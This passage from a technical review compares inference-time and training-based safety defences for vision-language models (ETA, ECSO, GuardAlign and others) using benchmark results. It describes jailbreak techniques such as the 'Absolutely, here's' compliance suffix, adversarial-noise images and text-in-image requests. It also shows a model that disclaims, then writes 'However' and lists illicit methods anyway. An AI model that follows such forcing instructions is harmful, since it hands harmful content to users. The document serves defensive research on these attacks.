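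*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) separates two such shortcuts in reasoning models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Some refusals depend on formatting common in safety training data, and others on sensitive words in harmless questions. A training method designed to weaken both shortcuts reduced over-refusal by more than 58% and the loss of safety under attacks on the formatting shortcut by up to 72%. Both errors fell together, which supports Chen and colleagues' view that they share a cause.

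These two studies concern reasoning about text. With an image, the model also has to work out what the request refers to before it can judge the harm. *SafeCoT* (2025) uses a small amount of data to train vision-language models to reason about the image and text together before deciding whether to refuse. In principle this suits the border question, where a model has to recognise the drugs or the suitcase first. But as with the misread station clock, careful reasoning doesn't help if the model misreads the picture. *SafeCoT* lists MSSBench, a set of 1,820 image–text pairs, among the tests for over-refusal. MSSBench is closer to a suitable test for the border question than benchmarks made up only of harmful requests.

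## ETA: reducing harmful answers without training

Developers can also reduce harmful answers without changing a model's weights. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts such methods by whether they act on the input, the model's internal states or the output. *ETA* (Ding, Li and Zhang, 2024), short for "evaluating then aligning", uses outside models to check both the image and a draft answer, and rewrites the answer only if both fail the checks.

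### How ETA checks and rewrites an answer

ETA works as follows:

1. CLIP compares the image with a sentence that lists kinds of unsafe content, such as violent, illegal or private material. A similarity of 0.16 or more counts as unsafe.
2. The model drafts an answer as usual. A text-only reward model with 8 billion parameters scores the draft, and a score of 0.06 or less counts as unsafe.
3. If the image or the draft passes, ETA returns the draft unchanged.
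4. If both fail, ETA discards the draft and starts a new answer with "As an AI assistant,".
5. The model writes five candidates for each sentence, and ETA keeps the one with the highest score.

The score for sentence $y_i$ is

$$S(y_i) = R(y_{\le i}) + \alpha_i\,\text{CLIP}(v, y_i), \qquad \alpha_1 = 0,\quad \alpha_i = 1/i \text{ for } i > 1$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score for the whole answer so far, and the CLIP term favours sentences that relate to the image $v$.

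Ding and colleagues give the reward model a fixed request for a safe answer in place of the user's question, and they don't give it the image. If the harm is in the image and the question looks harmless, a reward model given the question might score a refusal below a harmful answer.

One harmless example in the ETA paper shows a car being used as a weapon, and the user asks how to prevent such crimes. CLIP may well flag the image, but the draft answer recommends better policing and community programmes. It passes the second check, so the user gets it unchanged.

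In a harmful example, a user asks for illicit ways to exploit loopholes in the driver's licence system, and LLaVA-1.5 complies. Forcing the opening words isn't enough, because the model then says that it can't condone illegal activity, adds "However" and lists methods anyway. Choosing among candidate sentences is meant to stop this. With invented scores, the choice of a second sentence might look like this:

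| Candidate sentence | Reward score | Image match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers some examples of illicit methods | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.03 + 0.12 = 0.15 |
| Says that people should respect the licensing rules | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.22 |

In the published example, the full method produced an answer of the second kind.

### What ETA gains and what it costs

On SPA-VL's 265 harmful test questions, ETA lowered LLaVA-1.5 7B's unsafe response rate from 46.0% to 17.0%. The fixed opening alone lowered it to 30.9% and sentence selection alone to 32.1%, so the full reduction requires both.

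Rewriting the answer whenever either check failed was safer, with an unsafe rate of 11.7%, but it wrongly flagged 6.0% of harmless inputs and lowered TextVQA accuracy from 58.2% to 55.1%. Requiring both checks to fail cut false alarms to 0.3% and left accuracy almost unchanged.

These figures probably understate over-refusal. Under the reward model's instructions, an answer consisting of a single word, number or phrase should score high. Most TextVQA answers are that short, as are answers on the multiple-choice tests where ETA preserved the model's scores. A better test would require long answers to harmless questions about alarming pictures, like the one about the car.

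With ETA, GPT-4 Turbo's average grade for answers to SPA-VL's helpfulness questions rose from 7.6 to 8.5 out of 10, but GPT-4 Turbo was also told to grade harmlessness. In direct comparisons, ETA's answers beat or tied the unmodified model's 96.6% of the time. Ties are probably common, since ETA returns most harmless drafts unchanged.

The time ETA adds depends on the request. It raised LLaVA's average time per answer from about 0.23 to 0.28 seconds on one multiple-choice test and from about 0.22 to 0.36 on another. Harmful requests take much longer because the model writes a draft and then five versions of every sentence. *GuardAlign* (Zhu, Zhu et al., 2026) reports that ETA took 150 minutes on SPA-VL's harmful questions, compared with 37 for the unmodified model.

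### Replacing the image with a caption

*Eyes Closed, Safety On* (ECSO; Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the refusals that the language model learned from text. The vision-language model first drafts an answer, then checks whether the draft is harmful. If it classifies the draft as harmful, it writes a caption of the image relevant to the user's question and answers again using the caption instead of the image. The final prompt also includes an instruction to give a harmless and ethical answer.

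On eight categories of MM-SafetyBench, ECSO lowered LLaVA-1.5 7B's rate of harmful answers from about 51% to 14%. Some of the gain must come from the extra instruction, because ECSO's answers were safer than those the model gave to text-only versions of the same questions. Removing the image also helped, since 8.2% of answers on VLSafe were harmful when the model had only the caption, compared with 14.4% when it had both caption and image.

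ECSO can fail when the text also includes an instruction to comply. Ding and colleagues combined an image of adversarial noise with harmful requests that told the model to begin its answer with "Absolutely, here's". LLaVA gave unsafe answers to 97.5% of these, and to 95.0% with ECSO. They conclude that ECSO only limits the image's effect on safety and doesn't truly protect the model. Consistent with this, the rate fell to 25.0% when they kept ECSO's self-check but used ETA's rewriting, nearly as low as ETA's 22.5%. The self-check had evidently flagged most of the harmful drafts. ECSO's second answer, generated after the image was removed, was probably still unsafe because the instruction to comply remained in the text.

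### Shifting the internal states

Liu and colleagues, whose 2024 study traced unsafe answers to a shift in the model's internal states, try to reverse that shift directly. Let $h(v,q)$ be the internal state after the model reads image $v$ and question $q$, $h(q)$ the state for the question alone, and $h(\tilde v,q)$ the state with a meaningless image. The corrected state is

$$h^{*} = h(v,q) + \alpha\,\big[h(q) - h(\tilde v,q)\big]$$

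The bracketed term estimates the effect of having any image, so the correction is meant to preserve the content of the real image. The method applies the correction to the last token in every layer.

Calculating a separate correction for each request produced the fall from 61.5% to 3.2% on VLSafe described in the previous section. Using one average direction for all requests gave 5.4%. The separate corrections increased the time per answer on VLSafe from 1.13 to 1.42 seconds.

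Some of the "safe" answers are useless. When asked how to hurt people with skis, the corrected model replied that it wasn't sure what the user meant. With a weaker correction, it refused properly and gave advice on skiing safely. Both replies count as successes when measured by unsafe response rate. A later method, ShiftDC, removes only the part of the shift that relates to safety, according to *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026).

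### Guiding each word with a reward model

ETA chooses among sentences, but a reward model can also guide every token. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Immune*, change the probability of the next token $z$, given everything so far ($s$), to

$$\pi^{*}(z\mid s) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi(z\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,z)/\alpha}$$

$Q$ is the expected safety reward of the finished answer if $z$ comes next. The distribution has the same form as the ideal model in the derivation of DPO, but $Z$ is easy to compute here because it sums over only a few candidate tokens.

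Suppose the model assigns a probability of 80% to a token that leads into instructions and 20% to one that leads into a refusal. If the refusal's expected reward is higher by 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the refusal token's odds rise by a factor of $e^{2} \approx 7.4$ and its probability becomes 65%. This guidance lowered the success rate of text-based attacks on LLaVA-1.6 by 57.8% compared with the unguided model.

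Ghosal and colleagues argue that safety training can't be enough by itself, because it prepares a model for a fixed range of requests and an attacker can search for one outside that range. Guidance applied while the model is answering only has to handle the request it has received. This is an advantage against attacks designed for the unguided model. But an attacker with access to the guided system could search for requests that also fool the reward model, which Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge is open to attack.

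Estimating $Q$ can be slow because it depends on how the answer would continue. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on preference pairs to score each next token directly. Its method, TITA, multiplies the main model's probabilities by the small model's, raised to a power that sets the small model's influence. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the time per answer rose only from 1.2 to 1.4 seconds, and the share of captions naming an absent object fell from 37.1% to 10.5%. The paper tests hallucination but not harmful requests, and reports no coverage figures. The same design could use a model trained on safety pairs, but TITA's speed is not evidence that this would reduce harmful answers.

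### GuardAlign: hiding the unsafe parts of the image

Of the 2026 methods considered here, GuardAlign is the most effective on ETA's benchmarks. Instead of checking a draft, it splits the image into patches and uses CLIP to measure how closely each one matches descriptions of unsafe content. It then masks the closest matches, adds a safety prefix to the prompt and increases the attention the model's middle layers give to that prefix. The extra attention is meant to prevent the "However" problem, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the prefix losing influence.

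The table gives their unsafe response rates for LLaVA-1.5 7B. The FigStep images contain harmful requests as text. "Suffix" means the instruction to begin with "Absolutely, here's".

| Test | No defence | ECSO | ETA | GuardAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPA-VL, harmful questions | 46.0% | 23.4% | 17.0% | 10.3% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 40.5% | 15.9% | 15.8% | 9.7% |
| FigStep | 58.6% | 37.4% | 7.8% | 3.4% |
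| FigStep with suffix | 62.0% | 59.0% | 22.6% | 15.3% |
| Adversarial noise with suffix | 97.5% | 95.0% | 22.5% | 15.0% |

GuardAlign had lower rates of harmful answers than ETA on all seven models tested, though the difference was small for the safer ones. For LLaVA-OneVision, it was about four answers on SPA-VL. GuardAlign was also faster, taking 42 minutes on the harmful SPA-VL questions compared with ETA's 150.

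Accuracy on ordinary visual questions rose slightly, from 78.5% to 79.2% on VQAv2. However, those photographs rarely contain anything to mask, so the benchmark barely tests whether masking removes content needed for an answer. For example, GuardAlign might hide a wound in a photograph when someone asks how to treat it.

### Comparison with safety-trained models

Training usually gives a lower unsafe response rate than training-free methods. SPA-VL's preference training brought LLaVA-1.5's rate close to zero on the same 265 questions where GuardAlign reached 10.3%, though SPA-VL's training questions came from the same pipeline as the test questions. Liu and colleagues compared their correction with VLGuard's supervised fine-tuning, testing both on data that neither method was built around.

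| LLaVA-1.5 7B | VLSafe, unsafe | Jailbreak prompts, unsafe | LLaVA-Bench | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 61.5% | 21.5% | 79.2 | 68.0% |
| VLGuard, added after normal training | 0.2% | 2.3% | 88.1 | 67.3% |
| VLGuard, mixed into normal training | 2.0% | 0.8% | 87.8 | 69.3% |
| Correction, average direction | 5.4% | 8.3% | 78.7 | 65.9% |
| Correction, separate for each request | 3.2% | 4.5% | 77.3 | 66.1% |

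Fine-tuning was safer here and reduced ScienceQA accuracy less. The correction benefited somewhat from the test data, because the researchers set aside a fifth of each safety dataset to estimate its direction.

This comparison doesn't measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, but *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* reports it for VLGuard, which trains the model, and AdaShield, which only adds a safety prompt. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the average attack success rate fell from 38.8% to 14.4% with VLGuard and 14.5% with AdaShield. Across four models, however, the over-refusal rate was 8–13% with VLGuard and 24–31% with AdaShield.

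AdaShield may be an unfavourable example of training-free methods, because its prompt affects every request, while ETA intervenes only after two failed checks. *Evolving Contextual Safety in Multi-Modal Large Language Models via Inference-Time Self-Reflective Memory* (2026) tested training-free methods on matched safe and unsafe requests. AdaShield refused the most unsafe requests but also made answers to safe ones worse, while ECSO let more harmful answers through. ETA has not yet been compared directly with safety training on the same requests for both harmful answers and damage to safe ones. On SPA-VL's helpfulness questions, GPT-4 Turbo judged ETA's answers at least as good as those of the two VLGuard-trained models 55% and 57% of the time, which is close to even.

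Compute requirements also favour training for a busy service. VLGuard's fine-tuning took under two processor-hours and adds no time to each answer. From the timings above, ETA adds about 26 seconds to a harmful SPA-VL request and 0.1 seconds to a short harmless one, so its extra time would pass two hours after roughly 280 such harmful requests or 72,000 short harmless ones. This comparison is rough because the hardware differed. ETA also has to keep an 8-billion-parameter reward model in memory, which is larger than the 7B model it protects.

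### When the judge misses the harm

ETA returns the unprotected model's draft if either of its checks passes, which makes ordinary photographs a weak point. If a user attaches a holiday snapshot to a plainly harmful written request, CLIP should pass the image, and ETA then returns the draft even if the reward model gives it a very low score. VLSafe consists of such requests, but Ding and colleagues used it only in a separate experiment, not to test ETA.

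Harm that comes from the combination of image and text is also a problem for ETA. In the earlier example about taking the items in a picture across a border, CLIP might flag the drugs, but a reward model that doesn't take the picture as input could score a draft explaining how to pack "the items" as harmless.

*HazardArena* (2026) shows that a judge can catch some types of hazard and miss others. A 32-billion-parameter vision-language model checked each action planned by models that control robots. Given images and text, it caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but no property hazards. Fine-tuning one of the robot models on refusals instead cut its completion of unsafe tasks from 33% to 4%, and it still completed 36% of the safe ones. Training can also miss a category, but the average gives no evidence that it missed one entirely, as the judge did.

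Contrastive decoding has no external judge that could miss something, but its subtraction contains no direct information about harm and also changes harmless answers. The correction by Liu and colleagues also works without a judge, and they based its formula partly on M3ID, the contrastive method that removes the image. However, M3ID moves the output away from what the model would write without the image, while the safety correction moves the internal states towards those for text alone. Using a meaningless image should limit this conflict, but Liu and colleagues didn't measure whether the correction increases hallucination.

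### Using training and outside checks together

ETA also helps models that already have safety training. It lowered Llama-3.2-11B-Vision's unsafe response rate from 7.2% to 2.6% on SPA-VL and from 19.2% to 4.0% on MM-SafetyBench. If one of ETA's checks misses harmful content, the trained model may still refuse.

A training-free method can also supply training data. Gou and colleagues replaced the target answers in VLGuard with answers generated by ECSO and fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 7B on them. The resulting model was safer on MM-SafetyBench than one trained on the original answers, but less safe than ECSO itself in most categories. The fine-tuned model answers without the self-check or the caption, which saves the computation they require. *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (2026) has a similar aim. It gives the model extra context about a request's risks only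 during training, so the deployed model answers directly from the image and text.

Other developers train the judge instead. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) builds safety judges from Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Such a judge can evaluate the image and text together, which ETA's two separate checks cannot do.
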